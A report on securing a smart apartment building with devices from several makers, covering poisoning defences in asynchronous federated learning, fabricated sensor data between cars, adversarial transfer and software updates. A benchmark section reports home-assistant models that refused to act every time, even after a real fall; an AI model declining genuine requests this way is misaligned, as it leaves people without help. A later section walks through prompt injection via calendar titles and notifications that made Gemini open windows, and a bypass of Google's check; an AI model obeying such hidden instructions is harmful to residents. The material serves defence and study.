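*Byzantine-Robust Asynchronous Federated Learning via Feature Fingerprinting* (Shen, Peng and colleagues, 2026) presents Belisa, a method that avoids collecting private data by training a reference model on public data. Belisa compares how the devices' models represent inputs internally and groups the models to find malicious ones. Under five attacks, its average error rate was 0.42 times that of rival methods. Suitable public photographs may be easy to find, but public data on movement counts and temperatures in a particular kind of flat could be much harder to find.

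### Defences without trusted data

Buffered asynchronous SGD (BASGD) gives the server several buffers and assigns each device to one. The server averages the contributions within each buffer and, once every buffer has at least one contribution, takes the median or trimmed mean of the averages. However often a device contributes, it affects only its own buffer's average. *Buffered Asynchronous SGD for Byzantine Learning* (Yang and Li, 2020) recommends 2r + 1 buffers when the server uses the median, where r is the largest number of attackers expected.

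For 200 hijacked cameras, this means 401 buffers, so the server would have to wait for at least 401 contributions before each change, which is close to a full round. The building could instead have one buffer for each maker, as in the median across makers suggested earlier, so that contributing more often would not give hijacked cameras more influence.

Two details of BASGD could help an attacker. If any buffer stays empty for too long, the server clears all the buffers and reassigns the devices that are still responding. An attacker who jams the thermostats could therefore get hijacked cameras moved into the thermostats' buffer, so a server with one buffer per maker should turn this feature off. Yang and Li's proofs also count badly delayed devices towards r along with malicious ones, so a jammer can push r to its limit without hijacking any devices.

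*Asynchronous Byzantine Federated Learning* (2024) proposes another method, Catalyst, which sorts contributions into clusters to look for malicious ones. It also has to wait for a batch of contributions.

*SecureAFL* (Gao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) estimates missing contributions instead of waiting for them. Minghong Fang, a co-author, also led the work on *AFLGuard*, which described collecting trusted data as quite affordable for a service provider, but *SecureAFL* says such data are rarely available in practice.

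When a contribution arrives, the server first checks whether the device has changed its behaviour abruptly. It calculates

λ = (change in the device's contribution) / (change in the model it trained on)

where both changes run from the device's previous contribution to this one. The contribution passes if λ is no higher than the 80th percentile of all the values recorded so far.

The server then estimates what every other device would send if it trained on the current model:

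estimated contribution = last contribution + H × (current model − model it last trained on)

H describes how the device's contributions change as the model changes, and the server approximates H from recent history. For example, the thermostat last contributed +1, when the parameter was 10. If its contributions tend to shrink by 0.2 for each unit the parameter rises, its estimated contribution at 14 is 1 − 0.2 × 4 = 0.2. Finally, the server takes the median of the estimates, along with the new contribution if it passed the check.

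Each device has only one value in the median, however often it contributes, which seems to limit its influence. But the server records every λ, even for contributions it rejects, so attackers who supplied more than a fifth of the values and kept theirs high could raise the threshold until their own contributions passed.

| Defence | What the server needs | Attackers tolerated | Other conditions |
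|---|---|---|---|
| Zeno++ | Trusted data | Any number | The reference must stay reasonably recent |
| AFLGuard | Trusted data | Any number | The trusted data must resemble the devices' data |
| BASGD with the median | An estimate of the number of attackers | Fewer than half as many as there are buffers | Badly delayed devices count as attackers |
| SecureAFL | Each device's identity and past contributions | Fewer than half of the devices | Delays have a maximum |

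### How the defences performed

Gao and colleagues tested SecureAFL on four image collections and a set of driving data, using five attacks meant to ruin accuracy and five meant to plant backdoors. They simulated 50 devices, or 10 for the two largest tasks, and a fifth of them were malicious. The maximum staleness was normally 10. The table gives results for CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs used in many of the earlier tests.

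| Method | Error: no attack | Random noise | Min-Max | Adaptive attack | Split-trigger backdoor | Backdoor success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 22% | 80% | 84% | 86% | 86% | 100% |
| Kardam | 25% | 45% | 82% | 87% | 90% | 100% |
| BASGD | 29% | 81% | 88% | 89% | 85% | 97% |
| Zeno++ | 23% | 33% | 34% | 32% | 56% | 51% |
| AFLGuard | 25% | 37% | 39% | 37% | 42% | 30% |
| SecureAFL | 23% | 30% | 32% | 35% | 26% | 5% |

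SecureAFL's clearest advantage is against backdoors, none of which succeeded more than 10% of the time on any of the four image datasets. On Tiny-ImageNet, a harder dataset, AFLGuard and Zeno++ stopped backdoors about as well as SecureAFL. Zeno++ did slightly better than SecureAFL against the adaptive attack on CIFAR-10. On the driving data, where the model predicts a number, SecureAFL's error hardly changed under attack, while Zeno++ failed completely against three of the four attacks.

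When Gao and colleagues raised the maximum staleness to 50 on Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing images, the errors of two defences, Kardam and BASGD, rose rapidly, while SecureAFL's stayed stable. SecureAFL also had the lowest error when 40% of devices were malicious. Zeno++ and AFLGuard became vulnerable when data differed greatly between devices, because the trusted data they rely on no longer resembled many devices' data. The tests probably favoured those two methods, since the trusted data were 100 clean examples drawn from the devices' own collections. An operator relying on volunteers might have trusted data that match the devices' data less closely.

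These results don't show how SecureAFL would handle attackers who contribute more often than honest devices. The simulated server chose a device at random each time, so malicious devices got no more turns than the others. This matters because the check on abrupt changes is essential to the method. Without this check, the error on Fashion-MNIST reached 90% under both Min-Max and the adaptive attack, compared with 15% and 18% for the full method. Attackers who managed to raise the check's threshold might cause similar error rates. A daily quota on contributions would make that harder, and the server could also leave rejected contributions out of its records.

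The estimates are rough. Late in training, the typical error was still 59% of the size of the true contribution. SecureAFL must also keep a history for every device, which conflicts with the earlier advice to delete contributions after inspecting them. Gao and colleagues suggest adding secure aggregation for privacy, but it is hard to see how that would work, since a server that can read only sums has no individual histories to estimate from.

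### Limits that no defence can avoid

A mathematical result explains why each of these methods needs either trusted data or some limit on delay. *Collaborative Learning in the Jungle* (El-Mhamdi, Farhadkhani and colleagues, 2020) considers devices that learn together without trusting one another, while an attacker controls f of the n devices and can delay honest messages for any finite time. It proves that this problem is equivalent to a simpler one, averaging agreement, in which devices start with different lists of numbers and must end up close to each other and to the average of the honest devices' starting lists.

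They then proved that no method can achieve this if n ≤ 3f. The building is exactly at that limit, with 600 devices, 200 of them cameras. If all the cameras might be hijacked, it isn't safe to wait for more than 400 contributions, because the cameras may never reply. But the 200 missing contributions could belong to honest devices that are slow, which would leave 200 malicious contributions among the 400 received and no honest majority. If every message arrived on time, one of their methods would tolerate up to 299 attackers.

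Delay also limits accuracy. With f attackers and h honest devices, no asynchronous method can guarantee a result closer to the honest average than 2f/h times the largest difference between honest devices. Without delays, the limit is f/h. For 60 attackers and 540 honest devices, the limits are 22% and 11% of that difference. The unavoidable error would be zero if all the homes were alike, but real homes vary.

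El-Mhamdi and colleagues note that their limits apply even with a trusted server. Zeno++ and AFLGuard avoid these limits because trusted data give the server information that the proof doesn't account for. SecureAFL's claim to tolerate almost half of the devices being malicious depends on delays having a maximum. An attacker with a jammer may be able to delay updates beyond it.

The team also built two methods that need no server. One tolerates the largest possible number of attackers, just under a third of the devices, but trained slightly more than ten times as slowly as plain averaging. The other was at most 1.7 times slower when devices had similar data, but it requires that fewer than a sixth of the devices be attackers. These tests used up to ten powerful computers, including one attacker, so either method would probably be a heavy burden for sensors on a bridge.

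### Choosing how long to wait

*Optimizing Asynchronous Federated Learning* (Alahyane and Comte, 2025) shows that designers have to balance staleness against speed, because minimising staleness alone slows the system drastically. Most of this research aims to train a model as fast as possible. That goal is a poor guide for the apartment building, because residents' habits change over weeks and a poisoned model could affect the locks.

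The building's server could use day-long rounds, sending out one version of the model each evening and accepting one contribution per device until the next. A thermostat that sleeps for most of the day would still have time to reply. All the contributions would be based on the same version, so none would be stale, and the server could compare hundreds of them or take the median across makers. An attacker would gain nothing by contributing five times a day. Jamming would still keep some devices out, but the server could leave the model unchanged on any day when too few of one maker's devices replied.

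Three hundred daily rounds would take about ten months, so the makers should train the first version on volunteers' recordings and use the daily rounds only to adapt it. Asynchronous learning makes more sense when devices are out of contact for days at a time or the model has to adapt within hours. In those cases, the evidence favours testing each contribution against trusted data, with a quota for each device and a separate buffer for each maker.

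## Checking observations and instructions sent between devices

Filtering contributions protects only what devices learn, but devices also act immediately on what others report or request. The building's server can take a day to compare contributions, while a hub has perhaps a second to decide how the lock should respond to a camera's report. Cars that share sensor data have about a tenth of a second. A false message may be an observation ("the hallway is empty") or an instruction ("open the window"), and either can come from a device with valid keys and permissions.

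### How a device can invent or erase an object

Most research on false observations concerns cars, which share what they sense because buildings and other vehicles block each one's view. They can exchange three kinds of information. Raw data usually come from lidar, a sensor that measures distances with laser pulses. Intermediate features are grids of numbers that a model computes from raw data before producing its final output. Detected objects are that final output, such as "car, 12 metres ahead". Warehouse robots or corridor cameras could also share any of these.

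In *On Data Fabrication in Collaborative Vehicular Perception*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2023) studied how an attacker who controls one participating car can change what another car detects. To add a fake car to the raw laser data, the attacker's software places a 3D model of a car at the chosen spot, calculates where each laser beam would hit it, and replaces the real readings with those points.

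Erasing a real car is harder, because honest vehicles' readings of it stay in the merged data. Replacing the attacker's own readings of the car with bare road worked only 5% of the time, so the team searched for a shape whose points, mixed with the real ones, stop the detector from recognising a car. When vehicles share features, the attacker uses its own copy of the model to calculate which feature values raise or lower the detector's confidence at that spot. It does this one sensor cycle ahead so that the false data arrive on time.

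The table shows how often the attacks worked in simulated traffic with three to five connected cars, one of them malicious.

| What the cars share | Inventing an object | Erasing an object |
|---|---|---|
| Raw sensor data | 86% | 87% |
| Intermediate features | 90% | 99% |
| Detected objects | 99% | 0.3% |

The test for an invented object was lenient, since any overlap between a detected object and the target area counted as success. But the attacks also worked on recordings from three real cars on a test track. In one case, an invented vehicle made Baidu's Apollo driving software stop during a right turn. In another, erasing a car that was approaching from behind led to a collision in the emulated drive.

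As the last row of the table shows, if devices share only detected objects, a compromised device can add false detections but can't remove what other devices have reported. Corridor cameras meant to notice intruders should therefore share detections, and the hub should act on any credible one. That rule would be dangerous if a detection could unlock a door, because a compromised device could easily report a resident who isn't there.

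### Comparing a report with what others can see

The same team built a defence that looks for contradictions. Each car maps the space around it as free, occupied or unknown and broadcasts the map, which is about 10 kilobytes. The receiving car merges the maps, giving priority to its own. It then looks for detected objects in areas marked free, and for occupied areas where the shared system has detected nothing.

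This caught 81% to 84% of the team's attacks in simulation, depending on the type. The paper's summary gives a higher overall figure of 91.5%, with a false-alarm rate of about 3%. Much of the protection against invented objects came from the victim's own sensors. The defence flagged 80% to 85% of false objects, including ordinary detection errors, when cars pooled their maps, and 70% to 78% when the victim used only its own map. For missing objects, the rates were about 40% with pooled maps and 26% with the victim's map alone, so other cars' maps matter more there.

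The defence fails if no honest car can see the area in question. *Learning Mutual View Information Graph for Adaptive Adversarial Collaborative Perception* (2026) points out that defences of this general kind also reveal to attackers which areas the group can see. The building can avoid this by having each camera send its map only to the hub. A hub also prevents an attack that is possible in car networks, in which the attacker sends false data to one victim and truthful data to everyone else, so that a vote among the others finds nothing wrong.

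Delays can make accurate messages look false. A car travelling at 50 km/h moves 1.4 metres in a tenth of a second, so two accurate reports taken that far apart give different positions for it. Zhang, Jin and colleagues therefore have each sender attach an estimate of how every object is moving, which the receiver uses to bring all the maps to the same moment. They tested this by delaying each frame by a tenth of a second with 50% probability. With false alarms kept below 5%, the defence detected 60% of invented objects and 40% of missing ones, compared with 35% and 15% without the correction. The delays barely reduced the effectiveness of the attacks.

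People in the building move more slowly, but messages may arrive much later. A battery-powered sensor could report movement ten seconds after the person has left. The hub should compare readings by when devices took them and ignore any that are too old for the action. It should also log when each message arrived, because a hijacked device can attach a false time.

### False movements too small to stand out

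The survey *Multi-Agent Embodied Autonomous Driving (MAEAD)* (2026) treats consistency checks between participants as a core requirement for shared perception. It describes ROBOSAC, a method in which a car combines data from random groups of teammates and compares each result with its own perception to find a group without an attacker. Such methods work best when the attacker's data is far from the truth.

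*From Stealthy Data Fabrication to Unsafe Driving* (Zhang, Zhang and Mao, 2026) presents an attack that shifts a real car's apparent position towards the victim's lane by up to half a metre in each frame, without adding or removing any cars. The victim's tracking software registers the shifts as movement, and its prediction software extends that movement into a lane change, so the victim brakes for a car that is driving straight ahead.

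A half-metre shift is too small for the earlier defences to detect reliably. An invented car covers 8 to 10 square metres of road that others see as free, but shifting a four-metre car sideways by half a metre creates only about 2 square metres of conflict, below the map defence's threshold of roughly 2.7. Defences that compare whole feature grids do no better, because the attack alters only about 50 of some 140,000 positions. In tests on recorded traffic, the map defence caught at most 13% of these attacks. ROBOSAC caught at most 5%, even when the shifts were larger.

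The team then ran the attack against a simulated car that could react. It caused needless braking in 9 of 12 runs, and the victim lost an average of about half its speed within a second. In a reversed version, the attacker shifted a stopped vehicle out of the victim's lane, which delayed braking in 4 of 10 runs.

Their own defence, PoseGuard, narrows the search:

1. It picks out objects that could affect the car's next decision.
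2. It keeps those for which the shared result disagrees with the car's own sensors.
3. It compares the features that each participant sent for that small area and flags unusual differences.

PoseGuard caught 58% to 84% of the attacks in simulated traffic and about half in data from real roads, with a 5% false-alarm rate. At ten frames a second, a legitimate object checked in every frame could set off a false alarm every two seconds, although the first two steps should keep most objects from reaching that stage.

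A patient attacker can also evade PoseGuard, which mostly detects the amplification used to drown out honest participants. Without amplification, the attack still moved the object in 42% to 68% of single-frame tests, and PoseGuard caught only 9% to 15% of those attempts. Still, concentrating checks on whatever could change the next action seems sound, and it's easy to apply in a home. A hub needs to verify only the movement counts that would change the commands it sends to the lock.

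### When one maker's model shares another's weakness

An attacker who wants to hide from a camera may not have the AI model it runs. The attacker usually buys a similar product, makes an adversarial example for its model, and tries it on the target. An example that works on both is said to transfer.

Suppose three cameras each take three measurements from an image, multiply them by fixed weights, add the results, and report a person if the total is above zero. For an image with measurements of 0, 0 and 0.4, all three totals are 0.4. The attacker owns camera A, so they change each measurement by 0.1 in whichever direction lowers A's total, giving −0.1, 0.1 and 0.3.

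| Camera | Weights | Total before | Total after |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, the attacker's own | 3, −2, 1 | 0.4 | −0.2 |
| B, a similar model | 3, −1, 1 | 0.4 | −0.1 |
| C, a different model | −2, −1, 1 | 0.4 | 0.4 |

Camera B misses the person too, although the attacker has never seen its weights. Real models are far more complicated, but those trained for the same task on similar pictures often rely on similar features. Radanliev, Santos and Maple (2026) reviewed 78 studies in *Threats and vulnerabilities in artificial intelligence and agentic AI models* and named similarity of architecture among the main influences on whether attacks transfer. Cameras from two brands that adapted the same pretrained model would resemble A and B.

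Running different models on different devices doesn't help much against fabricated data, however. Zhang, Zhang and Mao tested a system in which cars with different models translate their features into a common format. When the attacker prepared false features on one model and sent them to a car running another, the attack succeeded in 87.5% of cases, compared with 73.3% when both cars ran the same model. The victim's model may have been easier to fool, so the difference doesn't show that mixing models makes attacks easier. But the translation preserved the false position, and no choice of model would have corrected it. These rates are little help in predicting how well printed patches would work, because a patch has to fool a camera through its lens.

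Using devices from different makers makes it harder for an attacker to avoid detection only if the devices' models fail differently and the hub responds when any one device detects the attacker. Suppose a patch hides a burglar from camera A 80% of the time, and from camera B as well on 30% of those occasions. If the hub raises the alarm when either camera sees someone, the burglar avoids the alarm 24% of the time. If the hub requires both cameras to see someone, the burglar does so at least 80% of the time, because fooling either camera is enough.

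### Instructions hidden in what a hub reads

Text, as well as false readings, can mislead a hub that runs on a language model. In prompt injection, the model follows instructions contained in text or other content that it should treat only as data. This works because the model receives its maker's instructions, the resident's request and any material it has looked up as one sequence. Developers can put markers around the untrusted part, but an attacker can write text that imitates the markers. The software developer Simon Willison argues that developers can't unambiguously separate the untrusted part from the rest in current models.

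Nassi, Cohen and Yair (2025), in *Invitation Is All You Need!*, showed what this means for a home. They attacked Google's Gemini assistant using their own accounts and appliances:

1. The attacker sends the resident a calendar invitation whose title contains instructions.
2. The resident asks Gemini about upcoming events, and the part of Gemini that handles the calendar reads out the title.
3. The title tells Gemini to wait until the resident says something like "thank you", and then to open a window.
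4. The resident thanks Gemini, and the window opens.

The attack worked because of the delay in step 3. Google had prevented the calendar component from starting the smart-home component by itself. Only a central model could do that, and the instructions stayed in that model's conversation until the resident's next remark. The same method switched on a boiler and the lights. Other invitations and emails leaked messages or started a video call. The attacker needed only an email address and, in some cases, a calendar that accepted invitations from strangers. Nassi and colleagues rated ten of their 14 attacks as high risk or worse.

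A device name could carry an instruction in the same way. If a guest gave a speaker a long name containing a command, the hub's model would read it whenever a resident asked which devices were connected. A hacked TV box could put the command in an error message, which the hub might read while diagnosing why the television had stopped. Both routes are inferences from how such hubs work, since the Gemini attacks used invitations, emails and shared documents. They deserve attention because makers rarely consider that an outsider can set a device's name.

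### What happened to Google's fixes

Nassi and colleagues told Google about the attacks in February 2025. Google's *Mitigating prompt injection attacks with a layered defense strategy* (2025) describes five layers: classifiers that look for malicious instructions, reminders to the model to stick to the user's task, removal of suspicious links, requests for confirmation before risky actions, and notices to users about blocked attacks. Nassi and colleagues estimated that a similar set of defences would reduce the likelihood of their attacks from "very likely" to "unlikely". They based this estimate on their judgement of how much skill and equipment an attacker would need, and didn't test it.

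Or Yair, one of the three, soon found a way past Google's security check. SafeBreach (2026), the security company where Yair works, reported that attackers could use messages from apps such as WhatsApp and Slack to take control of Gemini when it read a phone's notifications, and then operate smart-home devices. They hid instructions in a foreign language or in links that Gemini didn't read aloud. Expert Insights' *Any Messaging App Can Deliver a Gemini Hijack* explains that the attack exploited a difference between what the user perceived and what the check evaluated. The check could therefore treat an action as authorised when the user had not knowingly approved it.

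Google learned of the problem in August 2025 and fixed it in mid-November, according to SecurityWeek's *Gemini Voice Assistant Hijacked via Messaging Notifications*. The Hacker News (2026) found no evidence that anyone had used it in a real attack.

This sequence fits earlier experience with Gemini 2.0, where attackers who adapted to the defences did better in 16 of 24 cases, according to SecurityWeek. In *Google Workspace’s continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*, Gavish (2026), of Google's security team, writes that prompt injection is not a problem you "solve" and move on from. Google now generates variants of each new attack and uses them to retrain its classifiers and make Gemini better at ignoring hidden instructions. Gavish reports that this has reduced the number of successful attacks, but gives no figures. A building's manager should assume that the hubs will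 eventually obey a hidden instruction.

### Assistants that act too readily or hardly at all

An assistant with a camera and microphone also has to tell commands from ordinary household noise. For *PromptShield Home*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) recorded 17 short scenes in a home. In 14 of them, the right response was to do nothing, for example because the command came from a television or one person was talking to another. The other three contained two genuine commands and a real fall. The models could act, refuse or ask the user.

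| System | Wrong actions, out of 14 | Right actions, out of 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Simple detectors of wake words, poses and on-screen text | 14 | 3 |
| Model with video | 0 or 1 | 0 |
| Model with video and a transcript of the sound | 4 | 0 |
| Model with video and sound | 0 or 1 | 0 |
| Repeated votes, or three specialist roles | 0 or 1 | 0 |
| A further model judging between two others | 1 | 1 |

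The most accurate set-up refused to act every time, even after the fall, and scored 82% because most scenes called for no action. The decisions of the model with video and sound changed in 16 of the 17 scenes when the team repeated the test with different random settings, so its frequent questions to the user may not be a sign of prudence.

These results are only suggestive because the test used so few scenes. The team wrote down what simple detectors would do instead of running any, and every scene contained something that would trigger them. The models were also fairly small, with openly available weights, so a commercial hub might do much better. Still, a buyer should ask how often the hub acts when it shouldn't and how often it carries out a genuine request, because a useless hub can still have a good overall accuracy score.

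Zhang, Li and colleagues suggest pairing a sensitive physical sensor, such as an accelerometer, with a model that screens out false alarms. This would need care, because none of the nine model set-ups raised the alarm after the real fall. A model that could cancel alarms might therefore have cancelled the sensor's alarm for that fall.

### Checks a hub can make before it acts

A digital signature is a natural first check. The sending device uses a private key to compute a code from each message, and the receiver uses the matching public key to confirm that the key's holder sent exactly that message. If each message includes a counter, the receiver can also reject replayed messages. This stops a laptop on the building's Wi-Fi from posing as a camera.

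A signature proves who sent a message but doesn't prove that the message is true. A hijacked camera can sign false data with a genuine key, and an uncompromised camera can sign a misreading caused by a printed patch. In both studies of false data sent between cars, the attacker had a valid identity, so authentication could not have stopped the attacks. The invitation that caused the window to open did come from Google Calendar, but a stranger had written its title. The hub therefore needs to track who wrote each piece of text as well as which service delivered it. A correctly signed command may also come from a former guest whose delegated access should have ended.

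Attestation adds evidence about which software a device is running. It can expose some hijacked cameras, but not an adversarial patch that causes errors in the maker's own software. Zhang, Zhang and Mao consider it too slow for cars that must respond in real time, though speed matters less for a lock.

To check whether an observation is true, the hub needs a second source that the same attacker can't easily influence. The influence map shows which sources qualify. Two cameras of the same brand don't qualify, because one flaw could affect both. A camera and a light sensor that face the same television don't either, because the screen could affect both. A front-door contact sensor from another maker would be better evidence that somebody had come in. If there is no suitable second source, the hub should treat the report as unconfirmed and choose the action that would do the least harm if the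 report were false.

Ordinary software should keep hidden instructions from reaching the language model. It can reduce a thermostat's message to a number within a plausible range and replace a device's name with one chosen by the resident, so the model never sees text that a device or guest has written. A hijacked thermostat could still send a false temperature, but it could not send the model a command.

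Invitations and messages are harder to check because the assistant needs their wording. For these, Nassi and colleagues propose a fixed rule that stops the assistant from starting other components after it has read outside material, unless the user confirms. Their own attack was triggered by a later remark, so the rule must last for the whole conversation, and outside text must be kept out of the assistant's permanent memory. They also suggest running a request with and without the outside material and checking with the user when the planned actions differ. That would catch the window attack, but it would also interrupt a resident who had asked for the heating to follow the calendar.

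The resident's confirmation is the last check before an action that can't be undone, and the notification attack shows how it can fail. The request should come from fixed software that names the actual device and action, such as "Unlock the front door of flat 12?" The resident should answer by pressing a button in an app, because a spoken "yes" is too easy to attach to a different question. The hub should ask rarely, or people will approve everything. Opening a window should also need confirmation because, although it can be closed in a second, a burglar may already be inside. The lock should also keep its own fixed limits in case a resident approves something by mistake.

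Some actions should not wait for confirmation. A person who has fallen may be unable to give it, so a fall alarm should start a countdown and call for help unless somebody cancels it.

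## Updating devices from several makers

Every check a hub makes before it acts depends on software that the hub's maker can replace overnight. Updates repair flaws, but each one also lets someone outside the building change what a device does. With five makers, updates arrive on five schedules, and any of them may stop devices from working together.

### Software updates and model updates

A software update replaces the program on a device, and a model update replaces the parameters of its model. A maker can send either one alone, and the two need different tests. A programmer can usually identify the lines of code that a software update fixes and write a test for them. A model update may change millions of parameters at once, so its maker can only measure how often the new model is right on a set of examples.

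Both kinds travel as files and need the same protection in transit. The version of the occupancy model that the building's server sends out each evening needs it too, because an attacker who could swap that file could replace the model without poisoning its training.

### How a device can trust an update

The maker signs each update with a private key, and the device checks the signature, which stops forged files. But a three-year-old update also has a genuine signature, and so does an update meant for another product. The Update Framework (TUF), an open design for update systems, handles these cases with four signed lists, each with its own keys:

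1. The root list names the keys that the device should accept for every list. Its own keys stay offline, and changing it takes signatures from several of them.
2. The targets list gives the size and hash of each update file. (A hash is a short fingerprint that changes if anything in the file changes.)
3. The snapshot gives the version numbers of the lists that belong together.
4. The timestamp names the newest snapshot. It expires soon, often within a day or so, and the maker's server keeps signing new ones.

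The device checks the timestamp first, then the snapshot, the targets list and the file. It stops if a version number is lower than one it has already received, an expiry date has passed, or a hash doesn't match. The table shows how these parts counter the main attacks listed in The Update Framework's *Security*.

| Attack | What reaches the device | What stops it |
|---|---|---|
| Forgery | A file the attacker wrote | Signatures and hashes |
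| Rollback | A genuine old version with a known flaw | Version counters |
| Freeze | The same genuine lists every day, so the device never learns of a fix | Expiry dates |
| Mix-and-match | Genuine files that the maker never released together | The signed snapshot |
| Stolen key | A file signed with one stolen key | Separate keys, several signatures, a way to replace keys |
| Endless data | A download that never finishes | The signed file size |

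Mix-and-match attacks are a particular concern for devices that run models. Suppose version 5 of a camera's software records brightness from 0 to 255 and version 6 records it from 0 to 1. If an attacker pairs the new software with the old model, the model processes every image as almost black and reports every room as empty, even though both files are genuine. The maker should therefore list the software and model in the same snapshot.

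Version counters also let an attacker with a stolen key block updates. If the attacker announces version 999,999, the device will treat every later update as old. The maker can recover by replacing the stolen key through the root list and having devices discard the counters that depended on it.

Expiry dates are more contentious. Sigstore's *Why does it need to be so TUF?* calls the constant re-signing by far the most controversial part of the design, because it addresses a narrow threat. If the signing server is down for longer than the expiry period, the outage will look like an attack to every device. Each device also needs a clock that an attacker can't set back. Expiry dates still seem worth the trouble for the building, because someone on the local Wi-Fi who can block a camera's fix could otherwise keep exploiting the flaw. An expired list should trigger a warning to the manager but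 leave the heating on.

A car is the closest existing parallel to the building, because it contains many small computers from different suppliers. The Linux Foundation's *Secure OTA Updates for Vehicles with Uptane* (2017) explains that Uptane adapts TUF for cars by using two repositories. The image repository lists all available updates and uses offline keys. The director repository lists the updates a particular car should install and uses online keys. The car checks the director's list against the image repository, so an attacker who takes over the director can choose among genuine updates but can't add a malicious one.

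The building could use this arrangement. Each maker would keep its own image repository, and the manager would run the director, deciding when updates arrive without being able to alter them. A car manufacturer can require such a system, but the manager would have to persuade five companies to adopt it.

Small devices may not be able to run all these checks. Uptane's *Best Practices* warns that a computer able to check only a single signature has no truly secure way to invalidate a signing key. A thermostat with this limit can get new keys only by installing a new image, and it would check that image with the old key, which may have been stolen.

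SUIT, a project of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), defines a more compact update format for such devices. *CBOR-based SUIT Manifest* (Moran, Tschofenig and colleagues, 2026) specifies a manifest that describes the code or data in an update, where to find it, which devices it is for and how to verify it. A sequence number serves as the version counter. Because the format covers data as well as code, it can carry models. The specification was still a draft in June 2026.

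*Empowering IoT Firmware Secure Update with Customization Rights* (2025) collected information on 200 devices and found that commercial firmware generally offers automated, secure updates, while open-source firmware often lacks automatic updates and rollback protection. None of these protections helps when the maker itself signs a bad update.

### How long repairs take

The patch gap is the time between the publication of a security flaw and its repair on a given device. Much of that time can pass before the device's maker releases a fix, because the flaw is often in a component that someone else maintains.

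In *Aftershock*, Shehada and Qian (2026) tracked 17 Linux flaws that they had shown to be exploitable on Android, which is built on Linux. In eight cases, a fix reached Google's Pixel 9 or Pixel 10 phones during the study, a median of 181 days after Linux developers published it, or about 150 days after the flaw was listed in a public database. Nine other cases were still open when the study ended. Google's shared Android code received fixes much sooner, after a median of 21.5 days in the cases where it received them, so most of the delay came between that code and the phones.

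Regular updates don't guarantee that a particular flaw is fixed. For one of the 17 flaws, a corrected version of the shared code was available on 1 July 2026. The Pixel 10 still had an uncorrected version on 15 September, after three firmware releases, two of which had changed the Linux part of the system.

Eight cases on one company's phones are weak evidence about cameras and locks, though a small maker with less control over its components would be unlikely to do better than Google. However, *Dataset to Examine the Vulnerability Counts and Patching Behavior* (2023), an older study of 2,741 flaws at 104 vendors, finds that companies focused on connected devices released more patches on time than the others did.

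Some devices never receive a fix for a known flaw. Tay, Nath and colleagues (2026), in *Responsible Disclosure is a Two-Way Street*, ran 54 known exploits against emulated firmware from 566 models of router and camera. On 181 models, the latest firmware was still open to a flaw that nobody had disclosed for that model, and a scan of the internet suggested that about 1.04 million of these devices were online. The team counted 15 Netgear models affected by a single flaw, of which Netgear patched one. A manager who confirms that every camera has the latest firmware therefore can't assume that all known flaws have been fixed.

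The last delay occurs when owners try to install updates. In *Am I Just Dumb?* (2026), people tried to update consumer devices in 84 sessions, but only 38 ended in a verified firmware update. In 19, participants updated the phone app that controls the device, and in 27 they updated nothing. The 19 are more worrying because many of those participants seem to have thought they had finished. Their median frustration score was 25, compared with 10 for those who succeeded and 90 for those who updated nothing. Makers should install security fixes automatically, and the manager should read the version number from the device itself.

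### What a published patch gives away

Attackers can use a patch to find the flaw it fixes by comparing the old and new versions of the software and looking for the few functions that differ. If the new version rejects names longer than 64 characters, a longer name probably triggers an exploitable flaw in the old one. Keeping the security notice vague only slows attackers down, because they can compare the files without it.

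Lantronix, which makes converters that connect industrial equipment to networks, released a fix on 20 February 2026 for a flaw that let anyone run commands by typing them into the username field. Forescout (2026), a security company, recorded an attack on a decoy device on 5 April, 44 days after the fix and 16 days before Forescout published details of the flaw. Forescout thinks the attackers may have reverse-engineered the patch, but they could also have started from the flaw's entry in a public database, available since 11 March.

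Attackers are often quicker than that. *Exploited Before It Was Fixed?* (Bonhomme and Dulaunoy, 2026) cites a study of 138 flaws disclosed in 2023 and used in real attacks, in which the average time to exploitation was five days. AI makes attacks cheaper to develop. The agents that Shehada and Qian used needed a median of 14.3 hours and $321 to produce each working attack. Any average time to exploitation should be treated with caution, however, because Bonhomme and Dulaunoy found a dated patch for only 15.7% of the 3,758 exploited flaws they examined.

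Shared components make the problem worse in a building with devices from several makers. If the camera and hub makers use the same video library and the camera maker releases its fix first, attackers can learn from the fix how to break into the hubs. Tay and colleagues found a similar effect between old and new products. Of 41 exploits that worked on at least one discontinued model, 13 also worked on a supported model. Makers that share a component should agree on a release date, and the manager can use the inventory described earlier to see which other products to ask about.

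### A worked example

Suppose a maker's devices install a fix in exponential fashion, meaning that the same fraction of the remaining devices installs it each day. If the median delay is m days, the share still exposed after t days is:

share exposed = 2^(−t/m)

With a median of 30 days and an exploit on day 5, the share open to attack would be 2^(−5/30), or 89%, which is 178 of the building's 200 cameras. The table also includes a faster maker, a slower maker, and a second exploit date, day 44, which is how long the Lantronix attackers took.

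| Median delay | Exposed on day 5 | Exposed on day 44 | Average wait until the last of 200 devices is fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 days | 71% | 5% | 85 days |
| 30 days | 89% | 36% | 254 days |
| 90 days | 96% | 71% | 763 days |

Even the fast maker leaves most of its customers unprotected against an attacker who is ready on day 5. Its speed helps later. The last column matters most to a burglar who needs only one TV box, and every maker does badly there.

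More real devices may stay vulnerable than the formula predicts. Kopriva (2025), in *How quickly do we patch?*, looked at 30 months of scans for internet-facing systems with flaws that attackers were known to use. For most flaws, the number of vulnerable systems fell roughly in a straight line and then levelled off. If 40 of the 200 cameras never install the fix, the number exposed will never drop below 40, whatever the median.

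The manager therefore needs to protect the network between day 0 and the fix, for example by blocking the vulnerable service at the router or having the hubs ignore that maker's cameras.

### When one maker's new model upsets another's

Throughout the patch gap, devices in the building run a mixture of versions. This creates a security problem, and a model trained on one device's output may also fail when that output changes.

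Suppose the old camera model counted every movement, and counted 12 every five minutes in a busy living room. The new model counts each person once, so its count for the same room is 2. This is more accurate, but the hub's occupancy model learned from the old counts, in which a 2 usually meant a curtain moving in an empty flat. It now classifies the flat as empty, and the hub bolts the door while people are at home. The maker's own tests of the camera would show the improved accuracy but not this error.

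The two kinds of camera will also send different contributions, and a filter may reject those from the smaller group. Each device should therefore report its software and model versions with each contribution, backed by attestation where possible, so that the server can compare contributions from devices running the same versions.

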